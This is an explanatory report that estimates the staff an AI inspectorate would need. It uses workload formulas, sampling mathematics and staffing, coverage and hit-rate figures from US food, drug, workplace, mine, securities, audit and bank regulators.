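# How large an AI inspectorate would need to be, judged by existing regulators

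## What must be known to size an inspectorate?

An inspectorate is a public body whose staff check whether organisations follow rules, by visiting them, testing their products or examining their records. Governments run inspectorates for restaurants, medicine factories, banks, building sites and nuclear plants. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have legal duties in several jurisdictions, and somebody has to check that they meet them. AI oversight is so new that we can't yet tell from its record how many people this would take. We can estimate the number from older regulators, which have decades of figures on staff, visits and violations, if we know which figures to use and how to combine them.

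The UN's International Labour Organization's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) give labour inspectors three functions: enforcing the law, advising employers and workers on how to comply with it, and alerting the authorities to abuses that the law does not yet cover. To do this, inspectors may enter a workplace without notice at any hour, question staff alone, copy documents and take samples for analysis. This work takes time, and an inspectorate with too few people skips visits. Food Safety News' *FSA voices concern about lack of local authority resources for food safety* (2025) reports a warning from Britain's Food Standards Agency that local food teams in England lack sustainable funding for the checks the rules require, and that standards at businesses may fall if those checks do not happen.

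The ILO's 2022 guidelines reject any benchmark for labour inspectorates that rests only on inspectors per thousand workers, because the right number also depends on the size and nature of the workplaces, the number and complexity of the rules, and the practical conditions of a visit. In 2006 the ILO's governing body had considered one inspector per 10,000 workers reasonable in industrialised market economies, according to ETUI-REHS's *ILO advocates an ambitious programme to strengthen labour inspection worldwide* (2006). The ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) repeats the warning against relying on the ratio alone. It also treats counts of inspectors and inspections as inputs and outputs, and judges results by whether employers change their behaviour. A headcount ratio would make even less sense for AI, since the number of people a developer employs is a poor guide to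 how much there is to inspect.

### The workload formula

The alternative is to start from the work and divide it by what one person can do in a year:

**Inspectors needed = (sites × visits per year × hours per visit) ÷ productive hours per inspector per year**

A further share then covers managers, lawyers and support staff. For example, an invented inspectorate might have 1,000 sites, visit each one every two years, spend 80 hours on each visit and get 1,300 productive hours a year from each inspector. It would make 500 visits a year, which would take 40,000 hours and require about 31 inspectors. Adding 40% for managers, lawyers and support staff brings the total to about 43 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working year.

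Regulators size their teams in roughly this way. Food Standards Scotland's *Revised Guidance on Local Authority Food Law Enforcement Resource Calculation* (2022) tells Scottish councils to multiply the number of interventions of each type by the average time each takes, add the other food work, and divide by the working days in an officer's year. Its example subtracts 104 weekend days, 10 public holidays and 32 days of leave from 365, which leaves 219 working days. At seven hours a day, that is 1,533 hours. The invented example uses 1,300 hours because it also subtracts about 33 days for sickness, training and meetings.

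Hours per visit are easy to underestimate because they include more than time on site. In one category of food business in the Scottish example, a three-hour visit also needs an hour of travel and ten hours of preparation, report-writing and administration, making 14 hours in all. In the most demanding category the total is 33 hours, of which the visit and any revisit take ten. A team sized from time on site alone would have between a fifth and a third of the people required in these two cases. The ILO's guidelines say inspectors should spend most of their time visiting workplaces, which looks optimistic on these figures. Food Standards Scotland already includes managers' and administrators' time in the hours per task, so adding 40% for support to its figures would count some of the same people twice.

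American food regulators use a ready-made ratio of inspections to staff. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Voluntary National Retail Food Regulatory Program Standards* (2024) set one full-time-equivalent employee for every 280 to 320 inspections, with adjustments for riskier premises, longer travel and inspectors who split their time between programmes. The figure goes back to a 1976 manual that gave each inspector 150 establishments to inspect twice a year. Later guidance allowed eight to ten hours per establishment per year, or 1,200 to 1,500 hours per inspector, so 1,300 is a sensible middle value. The agency's worksheet for local agencies also counts re-inspections, complaint investigations and on-site training as inspections.

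The ratio does not apply to other fields, because the hours per visit differ so much. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) spent on average 9.7 hours on a safety inspection and 34.9 on a health inspection in fiscal 2008, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. With 1,300 productive hours a year, one inspector could make about 300 restaurant inspections, 134 OSHA safety inspections, 37 OSHA health inspections, or 16 of the 80-hour visits in the invented example. Hours per visit is the term in the formula most likely to make an estimate for a new field inaccurate.

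The units are also easy to misread. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, uses a legal unit called the "person-year of inspection", equal to 300 person-days. It uses a separate term, the "inspector-year", for the days an inspector is available after weekends and leave. At the Scottish figure of 219 days per person, one legal person-year would require about 1.4 people working for a year.

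Even a careful calculation depends on a decision about what the inspectorate should achieve. In 1980 OSHA set Oregon a benchmark of 47 safety officers and 60 industrial hygienists. Oregon later reassessed what a "fully effective" programme needed, using a formula that state officials had developed together (OSHA, 1994). The formula calculates how many inspectors a given schedule of visits requires, but whether that schedule is good enough depends on how many violations it would uncover.

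### Four different "detection rates"

People use "detection rate" loosely for four quantities. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 sites break a rule, inspectors visit 100 sites chosen at random, and a visit to an offending site uncovers the violation half the time. On average, the inspectors will visit 30 offending sites and catch 15 of them.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of sites that inspectors visit in a year | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
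| Hit rate | Share of inspections that record at least one violation | 15 of 100, or 15% |
| Sensitivity | Chance that an inspection finds a violation that is really there | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Overall detection probability | Chance that inspectors find a given violation within the year | 15 of 300, or 5% |

When inspectors choose sites at random, the overall detection probability is coverage times sensitivity, here 10% × 50% = 5%. With 30% of sites breaking the rule, the agency would find violations in 15% of its inspections. That hit rate is half the true violation rate, and an agency could report it accurately even though 95% of offenders go undetected that year.

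Targeting, which means choosing whom to inspect by predicted risk, complaints or past violations, weakens the link between these numbers. If complaints lead the inspectors to 100 sites of which 80 are offenders, they catch 40. The hit rate rises to 40% and the overall detection probability to 13%, while coverage and sensitivity stay the same. A high hit rate may therefore reflect good targeting, thorough visits or widespread law-breaking, and the hit rate alone is not enough to tell these apart.

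An inspectorate can calculate its coverage and hit rate from its own files. It can't calculate sensitivity that way, because nobody records a violation that nobody noticed. Measuring sensitivity takes a second, better inspection of the same site. Plant inspection and nuclear safeguards have long treated sensitivity as a separate term. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an International Plant Protection Convention standard for checking traded plants for pests, calls it "efficacy of detection" and warns against assuming that it is 100%, because an infected plant may show no symptoms and inspectors make mistakes. The IAEA splits detection probability into the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of recognising it as defective. It also distinguishes items missing nearly all their nuclear material from those missing some of it or only a small fraction, since a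 method that detects the first kind may miss the others. Sensitivity depends on the kind of violation and the inspection method, so an inspectorate will have several values of it.

### What a sample can reveal

Most inspectorates look at a sample, and probability theory gives the chance that the sample contains something wrong. Let q be the share of units that are faulty. One random draw is clean with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of drawing at least one faulty unit is therefore:

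**1 − (1 − q)^n**

If 5% of units are faulty, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one faulty unit. A 95% chance requires 59 draws. If only 1% of units are faulty, it requires about 300, and if 0.1% are, about 3,000. Inspectors who miss some faults have a lower chance of finding one, which can be calculated by multiplying the share of faulty units, q, by the sensitivity, the share of faulty units that inspectors recognise. With 20 draws, the chance falls from 64% to 56% if inspectors recognise 80% of faulty units, and to 40% if they recognise half.

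The formula covers only whether inspectors will find at least one case. If 50 of 1,000 units are faulty, a sample of 20 will contain one faulty unit on average, and the other 49 will be missed. Such a sample helps show whether a problem exists but does little to fix it. A sample with no faulty units doesn't prove that there are none, only that, at some level of confidence, they are rarer than a certain level. According to the IPPC standard, targeted samples don't support even that conclusion, because the inspector has deliberately picked units that differ from the rest.

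The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the draws are independent. If all 20 units come from the same company and share a single faulty procedure, they are either all faulty or all sound. The 20 draws then carry as much information as one, so the chance of finding the fault is 5%, not the 64% the formula gives. Real cases usually lie in between. Pests cluster in a shipment, for example, and the IPPC notes that clustering always lowers the chance of finding them, though in most shipments the effect is small.

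The other assumption is that inspection does not change the units being inspected. This holds for fruit in a crate but is much less safe for organisations, which can tidy up before a visit or move things out of sight. One remedy is the ILO's rule that inspectors may enter without notice. A state might also lend nuclear material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice, and the IAEA can counter this by inspecting both plants at the same time or by arriving on random dates at short notice.

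Small populations need a different calculation because each inspection noticeably reduces the number of units left to sample. The IAEA uses n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number of items to inspect, N the total number of items, D the number of defective ones and β the accepted chance of missing them all. For a 90% chance of selecting at least one offender among 1,000 sites, inspectors must visit about 45 sites if 50 offend, 206 if ten do, and 900 if only one does. At 80 hours a visit, this would require 3, 13 or 55 inspectors respectively.

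If there is only one offender, the chance of finding it equals the share of firms inspected. The chance that a target such as "inspect 10% of firms" will find an offender therefore depends on how many offenders there are. If 5% of firms offend, inspecting 10% of 1,000 firms will almost certainly find a case, but inspecting 10% of 20 firms will miss the only offender nine times in ten.

### Two meanings of "credible"

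How much detection is enough depends on what an inspectorate is for. To deter violations, it must find them often enough that offenders expect to lose more than they gain, and the rate required depends on the penalty and the potential gain. Where one violation could be catastrophic, an inspectorate is credible only if it misses almost none. The IAEA seeks both to deter states through the risk of early detection and to give other countries "credible assurances" that nuclear material is where it should be. It concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and that deterrence is essentially unquantifiable.

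Random sampling can deter violations well, because any firm might be visited even in a year when most are not. The need for assurance against a rare catastrophe is a reason for full-coverage inspection, in which inspectors visit every firm or site on a fixed schedule. The IAEA's agreements allow continuous inspection of plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

In the invented example, an inspectorate of 43 people, including support staff, can visit each site every two years. If inspectors detect a violation on 50% of visits, they find a quarter of violations in a year. Visiting every site annually would take 86 people, who would still miss half. Finding about 97% through repetition alone would take five visits per site a year and about 430 people. That figure assumes that each visit is an independent chance to notice the violation. If inspectors miss it because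 the firm has falsified its records or because their test cannot detect it, they will probably miss it on the fifth visit too, and longer visits or better tests would be a better use of the extra hours.

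## How many people inspect food, medicines and workplaces, and how much do they cover?

Staffing and coverage vary widely among four US federal inspectorates. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) has inspectors in meat, poultry and egg plants every working day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visits other food factories and medicine makers every few years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects a small fraction of the millions of workplaces it oversees, while the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must by law inspect every mine two or four times a year.

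Unless dated otherwise, the figures below are for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Coverage is the number of inspections divided by the number of sites, which slightly overestimates the share of sites inspected because some are visited more than once. A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

| | FSIS | FDA, medicines | FDA, US food plants | OSHA (federal) | MSHA |
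|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 7,100 | 5,953 | About 75,000 | About 5.8 million (estimate) | 12,568 |
| Inspectors | 7,259 field staff | 210 | 432 (July 2024) | 618 | 1,213 enforcement staff |
| Inspections a year | Daily presence | 1,309 | 8,353 (average, 2018–23) | 30,273 | 20,007 (2024) |
| Coverage | All | 22% | 11% | 0.5% | Nearly all, two or four times a year |
| Time per inspection | Continuous | Up to 144 hours (estimate) | 1 to 4 days | 9.7 hours (safety), 34.9 (health), in 2008 | 23 to 27 hours on site (estimate) |
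| Hit rate | – | 78%, or 18% for serious violations | – | Over 85% in Maryland's state programme | – |
| Usual penalty | Loss of inspection, which stops production | Warning letter | Warning letter | $4,678 per serious violation | $714 per citation |

### Meat plants

FSIS is part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). At the end of September 2025 it had 7,259 permanent field staff for 7,100 establishments, according to USDA, or about one per establishment. Inspectors must examine every carcass, so a large slaughterhouse needs several on each shift, while one inspector can cover a few small processing plants in a day. USDA had about $1.5 billion available for FSIS in 2025, including fees from industry, or roughly $210,000 per establishment.

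A hit rate means little when inspection is continuous, because almost any plant will break some rule during a year. FSIS also has little need for fines, because plants can't sell meat without the federal mark of inspection and have to stop production if they lose their inspectors.

Counts of the staff lost since 2025 differ. Investigate Midwest's *After USDA cuts, complaints over food safety spike* (2026) reports a fall of about 9% between January and June 2025, and Food Safety Magazine reports a loss of 874 people over the fiscal year. USDA's own tables show a smaller net fall in permanent field positions, from 7,643 to 7,259, or 5%. The loss was concentrated among junior staff. Field positions in two of the lower pay grades, GS-5 and GS-7, fell by 464, more than the whole net decline, while the largest grade, GS-9, grew by 170. A hiring freeze would produce this pattern, because existing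 staff would be promoted and nobody would replace them. In May 2026 USAFacts counted 7,316 FSIS employees, 26.4% fewer than in 2012.

Consumer complaints about meat, poultry and egg products rose nearly 40%, from 1,443 to 2,016 in 2025. The increase coincided with a loss of 5% to 10% of staff, but that loss seems too small to explain all of it, and complaints can rise for other reasons, such as publicity about a recall.

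### Medicine factories

At the end of fiscal 2025, 5,953 sites made medicines for the US market, according to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. FDA carried out 1,248 manufacturing-quality inspections that year and accepted another 61 by foreign regulators whose work it recognises. At that rate a site would be inspected every four and a half years on average, but FDA does not inspect sites in turn. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, FDA uses a statistical model to rank sites by risk and plans its routine "surveillance" inspections from the ranking. It also makes "for-cause" inspections in response to specific concerns raised by complaints, defect reports or earlier violations, and "preapproval" inspections before it approves a new drug.

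Coverage depends on which sites an agency counts. GAO's figures for fiscal 2019 show about 1,700 drug inspections for about 4,200 establishments, or 40%, almost double the 2025 rate. Part of the fall is because FDA made fewer inspections. The rates also differ because GAO's count includes preapproval inspections and FDA has since added 1,704 sites that handle medical gases to its list. The legal register is even longer, with 13,711 drug establishments, including blood establishments and makers of medicated animal feed, according to FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

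After each inspection FDA assigns one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Share in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | Investigators found no deficiencies, or only insignificant ones | 22% |
| Voluntary action indicated | They found deficiencies, but FDA leaves it to the firm to correct them | 60% |
| Official action indicated | They found deficiencies serious enough to warrant regulatory action | 18% |

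The same inspections therefore have a hit rate of 78% if every significant deficiency counts, or 18% if only the serious ones do. Most of these inspections lead to no formal sanction. The law firm Reed Smith counted 249 warning letters about drugs in fiscal 2025, compared with about 1,900 drug inspections of all types. That ratio overstates how often an inspection leads to a letter, because many of the letters came from a single crackdown on deceptive advertising in September 2025.

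FDA has few drug investigators. Sweeney (2025) gives a total of 210 for human and animal drugs, and GAO's figures for June 2024 imply a similar number, with about 267 positions and 51 vacancies. Between October 2021 and June 2024, FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost 105. It attributed the departures to frequent travel, pay, poor training, workload and work-life balance. A new inspector may need two to three years to train fully, according to GAO, so an agency loses capacity even if it replaces everyone who leaves. In fiscal 2023 FDA made 36% fewer drug inspections than in 2019, and it blamed the drop partly on a shortage of investigators.

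In March 2025 FDA's parent department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA staff. Drug inspections still rose that fiscal year, from 972 to 1,248. Nearly all of the increase was in domestic inspections, which rose from 432 to 702, while foreign ones rose only from 540 to 546. A routine drug or device inspection costs FDA about $52,000 in the United States and $78,000 abroad, not counting the fees that industry pays towards the work. The total number of inspections can therefore stay steady while the agency does fewer of the more expensive foreign ones. As of March 2026 FDA was still hiring to fill vacant investigator positions, according to GAO.

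### Food factories

FDA's food inspectors cover far more sites with about twice as many people. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* counts about 75,000 domestic facilities, of which more than 17,000 are high-risk. A 2011 law requires FDA to inspect the high-risk ones at least every three years and the rest at least every five. Meeting that schedule would take about 17,300 inspections a year if they were spread evenly. FDA averaged 8,353 a year from 2018 to 2023, a period that includes the pandemic.

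Even this average overstates how much FDA inspects, because it includes attempts that failed when investigators found a plant idle or out of business. Such attempts made up nearly a third of the domestic inspections that FDA counted towards its legal targets. FDA almost met those targets in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 it missed the deadline for 49% of the high-risk facilities due for inspection and nearly 74% of the other facilities due, and the overdue visits added to the next year's workload. A 2025 audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, also found gaps in these inspections.

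A routine domestic FDA food inspection takes one to four days and costs about $28,600 at a high-risk facility and $14,900 elsewhere. Foreign inspections take two to five days and cost about $38,700. FDA interprets the 2011 law as requiring 19,200 foreign food inspections a year, but it averaged 917, enough to cover 0.7% of the roughly 125,000 foreign facilities. Officials told GAO that the target was unachievable, and GAO found that FDA had not worked out how many foreign investigators it needs.

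In July 2024 FDA had 432 food investigators, 90% of full strength, according to Food Safety Magazine. As with medicines, inspections rose after the cuts began, from 10,220 for food and cosmetics in fiscal 2024 to 11,760 in fiscal 2025, according to Reed Smith. Warning letters about food and cosmetics fell from 148 to 93. Food Safety Magazine also reports that FDA has not expanded unannounced foreign inspections as it promised in May 2025, at least for food.

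### Workplaces

OSHA plans "programmed" inspections itself, by picking industries and operations with known hazards, and makes "unprogrammed" ones in response to events. In fiscal 2025 it made 13,962 programmed inspections (46%) and 16,311 unprogrammed ones (54%). The unprogrammed total included 6,664 inspections after complaints, 6,079 after referrals, and 909 after deaths or catastrophes. By contrast, about 90% of FDA's routine and for-cause inspections of drug and device makers are routine.

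OSHA responds to urgent events first. It tries to open an investigation within one working day of a death, and it responded to 30,887 complaints in fiscal 2025, many by phone or fax without a visit. So when staff numbers fall, planned inspections fall fastest. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* estimates 22,040 inspections for fiscal 2027, of which 70% to 80% will be unprogrammed. That leaves between 4,400 and 6,600 planned inspections, less than half the 2025 number.

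OSHA had 1,375 full-time equivalents in federal enforcement in fiscal 2024 and 1,271 in fiscal 2025. Its budget provides for 1,176 in 2026 and requests 1,072 for 2027. Safety+Health's *Labor secretary* describes an exemption for inspectors from the government's 2025 resignation programme, but staffing still fell. Inspections fell by 13% in fiscal 2025, and OSHA planned 20,855 for fiscal 2026, a further drop of 31%.

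OSHA's target for an index that gives more credit for complex cases is also about half the 2025 result, so a move towards fewer but harder inspections does not seem to justify the drop. In *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*, Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller (2026) report, from internal OSHA statistics, that citations for wilful violations, the most serious category, fell by 42% between April and September 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, while inspections fell by 20%.

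The best-known measure of OSHA's coverage comes from the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions. Its 2026 report *Death on the Job* counts 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 in state-run programmes for 12 million workplaces (cited in Gaulin, 2026, *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*). At current staffing, federal OSHA would need 191 years to inspect every workplace in its jurisdiction once. The Economic Policy Institute earlier put the figure at 185 years.

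The calculation divides workplaces by inspections per year. With the 30,273 inspections of fiscal 2025, 191 years implies about 5.8 million workplaces under federal jurisdiction. The number could be higher. State programmes cover just over 40% of US workers, and if they covered the same share of workplaces, about 7 million would be left for federal OSHA, and the interval would be nearly 240 years. The result also changes with the choice of inspections:

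| Inspections counted | Number a year | Years to visit 5.8 million workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| All, fiscal 2025 | 30,273 | 191 |
| All, planned for fiscal 2026 | 20,855 | 277 |
| Programmed only, fiscal 2025 | 13,962 | 414 |
| Programmed only, fiscal 2027 (25% of the estimate) | 5,510 | About 1,050 |

A workplace with no complaints or serious injuries depends on programmed inspections, so the last two rows describe its position better than the headline figure. These intervals don't predict when a particular employer will be inspected. About half of all inspections are in construction, and Congress bars OSHA from routine safety inspections of firms with ten or fewer employees in industries with low injury rates. A large foundry can expect a visit much sooner than a small office, which may never have one.

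At the 2025 pace, visiting all 5.8 million workplaces every year would take about 118,000 federal inspectors. Over 35 years, the number of establishments OSHA is responsible for has grown by 85% and the number of workers by 44%, according to AFL-CIO figures in Common Dreams. Counting state inspectors too, there is one inspector for every 93,877 workers, compared with one for every 54,952 in 1991, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The ILO's old benchmark for industrialised countries was one inspector per 10,000 workers.

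Federal OSHA's average penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal 2025, and the median penalty after a worker's death was $16,550. If an employer with one serious violation had the average chance of being inspected, and inspectors were certain to find the violation, its expected penalty would be about $24 a year.

### Mines

For mines, by contrast, Congress set the inspection schedule in law. MSHA must inspect every active underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) lists 12,568 mines in fiscal 2025 and an average of 41 hours of on-site inspection per mine over the year. Coal mines averaged 224 hours and other mines 21, so a staffing estimate based on the overall average would be far too low for an inspectorate that covered only coal.

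MSHA reports that it completed 100% of its mandatory inspections in fiscal 2025, but this figure excludes mines in the Pacific territories and visits on which inspectors could not get in or found the mine idle. According to Mining Connection, the Labor Department's inspector general found that MSHA had not inspected 176 mines for at least two years in a row, and some for four, after it changed its rules for mines that were initially inaccessible. MSHA made 20,007 regular inspections in 2024, or 1.6 per mine, which is below the legal minimum of two. Idle mines may explain much of the gap. Coverage is still far higher than at the other agencies that rely on visits, and the 176 mines are 1.4% of the total.

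The staff cuts have had less visible effect at MSHA than at OSHA. On-site hours per mine fell only from 42 to 41. But the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026), which puts MSHA's losses by early 2025 at about 200 employees, or 10%, cites a union representative who said that inspectors were barely keeping up with mandatory visits. The AFL-CIO says that MSHA has too few inspectors to meet its legal duty, according to El Semanario (2026). Enforcement staff fell from 1,249 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 to 1,213 in 2025, and MSHA has requested 1,167 for 2027.

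The fixed schedule probably helps explain the difference, since OSHA can drop a planned inspection without breaking the law and MSHA can't. MSHA fell slightly short of its target for comprehensive health inspections, which the statute does not schedule, inspecting 35.1% of metal and nonmetal mines against a target of 37%.

### From inspections to headcount

American restaurant inspectors each make about 300 inspections a year. Federal OSHA inspectors each made about 49 in fiscal 2025, and FDA's food investigators about 24 in fiscal 2024. FDA's drug investigators each made about nine, counting every type of drug inspection. An investigator with 1,300 productive hours a year could spend at most 144 hours on each of nine inspections, including preparation, travel and reports. The actual time is lower because investigators have other duties.

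These agencies also offer a test of the workload formula. At 2008 average times per inspection, OSHA's 2025 inspections would have taken about 420,000 hours, the productive time of 323 people. OSHA had 618 inspectors and 1,271 enforcement staff in all. MSHA's averages imply between 440,000 and 520,000 hours on site, the productive time of 340 to 400 people, and it had 1,213 enforcement staff. Both agencies had three to four times as many enforcement staff as the inspection hours alone would suggest. The rest of the staff's time goes on travel, paperwork, complaints that don't lead to a visit, disputed cases, training and management.

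OSHA has roughly one other enforcement employee for every inspector, which suggests that the invented example's 40% allowance for managers, lawyers and support staff is too low. However, some of those other employees may be supervisors or trainees who also inspect.

Spending per site rises with the level of coverage. FSIS spends about $210,000 a year per plant to keep inspectors there daily. MSHA's enforcement budget comes to about $21,000 per mine for two or four visits a year, and OSHA's comes to about $42 per workplace.

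### Why hit rates mislead

The share of FDA drug inspections that ended in "official action indicated" rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, mainly because FDA stopped most routine visits during the pandemic and kept the urgent ones. For-cause inspections outnumbered surveillance inspections in 2021. Total inspections fell from 1,671 in 2019 to 365 in 2021. Applying the percentages to these totals gives about 217 serious cases in 2019 and 110 in 2021, so the number found fell by about half even as the share rose. The share returned to about its old level in 2023 as routine visits resumed.

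Mines show the same effect. In 2024 MSHA issued nearly five citations per regular inspection. Over two years it also made 343 "impact inspections" at mines it had singled out for extra attention, and found 5,246 violations, or about 15 per inspection. If an agency made only impact inspections, it would report three times as many violations per visit, even though the condition of the mines had not changed.

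Planned inspections are targeted as well. Maryland runs its own workplace-safety programme under OSHA's oversight. Maryland Occupational Safety and Health's *FY 2025 State OSHA Annual Report (SOAR)* gives a hit rate of more than 85%, with 73% of inspections planned. If the programme chose its planned inspections by hazard, as federal OSHA does, the rate is a poor guide to Maryland's ordinary shops and offices. Only inspections of randomly chosen sites, which some workplace-safety programmes have tried, would give a rate free of this bias.

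The conditions of a visit can also affect what inspectors find. In fiscal 2025 FDA found serious deficiencies in 21.6% of its inspections in the United States and 8% of those in China. Chinese factories may have been in better order, but FDA has also generally announced its foreign inspections in advance, often by eight weeks or more, and relied on the factory to provide translation. In 2022 it began a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China, partly to learn how much advance notice affects the results. By May 2024 it had made only 16 unannounced visits in China.

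If coverage is high enough, a hit rate can at least set limits on how common violations are. FDA found serious deficiencies in 18% of 1,309 inspections, or about 236. The share of all 5,953 sites with serious deficiencies would be about 4% if every uninspected site was sound, and 18% if the uninspected sites were as bad as the inspected ones. The true share is probably between the two, because FDA targets riskier sites, though it would be higher if investigators missed many deficiencies. For an agency with OSHA's 0.5% coverage and Maryland's 85% hit rate, the same calculation would put the share of workplaces in violation anywhere from 0.4% to 85%, a range too wide to be of much use.

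## How are financial firms, auditors and nuclear plants inspected, and by how many people?

US financial and nuclear regulators oversee far fewer organisations than OSHA or the FDA, and most of them spend much longer on each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the most like OSHA and the FDA, because it examines only about one investment adviser in seven each year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and reviews a sample of their audits. Bank supervisors work at the largest banks all year, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

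### Investment advisers

Investment advisers manage money for clients, and many run private funds. In fiscal 2023 the SEC examined 2,362 advisers, about 15% of the total, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC: Private funds' assets exceed banks'*. This implies about 15,700 advisers and an average of nearly seven years between examinations. The SEC forecast 2,282 examinations for fiscal 2024 and 2,324 for 2025, or 14% of advisers each year.

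Keeping coverage steady is hard because the industry is growing. The number of advisers rose by more than 2,300 in five years, almost as many as the SEC examines in a year. Over the same period, the assets they manage rose by about $30 trillion, and the number of private funds grew by 54% to about 56,000. Coverage is measured by the number of firms examined, so it doesn't show that examiners now have more to check at the average firm.

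The SEC asked for 23 more examination posts for fiscal 2025. A year later, it planned for significantly fewer staff in every major division and expected to examine a significantly smaller share of advisers and broker-dealers, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Its fiscal 2027 request includes $468.5 million for examinations, less than in 2026. The lawyer Jessica Magee warns in Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) that newly registered advisers could wait longer for a review.

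Morgan Lewis also expects the SEC to conduct more of its examinations by correspondence. That would help maintain coverage, but examiners would probably miss more problems, because an examiner who never visits has less chance to question staff alone or see how the office works.

### Auditors

Public companies must hire a private audit firm to check their accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those audit firms. This is one of the closest existing parallels to public oversight of private AI auditors. The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Six firms audit enough companies to be inspected every year. The biggest four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG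 and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk and partly at random, and review chosen parts of each without repeating the audit. The most widely used result is the share of reviewed audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. An audit can have this deficiency even if the company's accounts are correct.

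The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four in its 2025 inspections. If it had chosen them all at random, it would have had a 96% chance of picking at least one deficient audit at a firm where 5% of audits were deficient, and a 47% chance at a firm where 1% were. A sample of that size is therefore large enough to reveal a common problem at a firm, but it could easily miss a single disastrous audit.

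The Big Four's results have improved sharply:

| Inspection year | Deficient audits, Big Four | Deficient audits, Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | – |
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of the Big Four's latest improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The change could have been in the audits, the choice of audits to review, or the PCAOB's willingness to record deficiencies. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, treats the fall in deficiencies as a sign of meaningful progress but cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

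CLS Blue Sky Blog is more sceptical. On the earlier trend, the rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025, and unlike the year before, the PCAOB published no study to explain the better result. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart and came out in August 2026, whereas the previous year's came out in March. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report's findings with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

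A change in which audits are selected could have the same effect, because the PCAOB's deficiency rate, like FDA's during the pandemic, depends on how risky the chosen cases are. Publishing a separate rate for the randomly chosen audits would help settle the question, but it would not show whether the board had become more lenient.

The PCAOB has more than 500 inspectors, who examine between 220 and 230 audit firms a year, according to a PCAOB board member. In its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, the PCAOB gives a budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4% from 2025, and expects its total headcount to fall from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members since early 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

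Some board members wanted deeper cuts. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one argues that if rising deficiency rates had justified more staff, falling rates should justify fewer. That follows only if audits would stay good with less inspection. If firms improved because they expected inspection, cutting it could undo the gain, and less thorough inspections will also find fewer deficiencies. Christina Ho, then a board member, gave another reason for a smaller budget, according to the law firm King & Spalding. She expected inspectors to spend less time on individual audits in 2026 and more on the systems firms use to control the quality of all their audits.

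### Banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold about two-thirds of US banking assets. It had 3,138 employees in fiscal 2025, of whom 66%, or about 2,070, were examiners, according to the annual report in Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026). The OCC supervised 1,010 institutions, so it had about two examiners for each.

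The number of examiners per bank varies widely around this average, because 695 of the banks have less than $1 billion in assets and 54 have more than $10 billion. If each of the 956 smaller banks and foreign branches took one examiner's full working year, about 1,115 examiners would be left for the 54 largest banks, or around 20 each. The true average may be lower, since some examiners work on policy or training, but the very largest banks would have far more examiners than a bank with $11 billion in assets. The OCC has a separate supervision group for banks with more than $500 billion in assets or a foreign parent, according to American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move*.

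Bank examiners check whether a bank obeys the law and judge how well it manages its risks. They raise most problems in confidential letters that tell the bank what to correct. Formal action is much rarer. The OCC took 25 formal enforcement actions against banks in fiscal 2025, about one for every 40 institutions. Two of these were fines, totalling $450 million.

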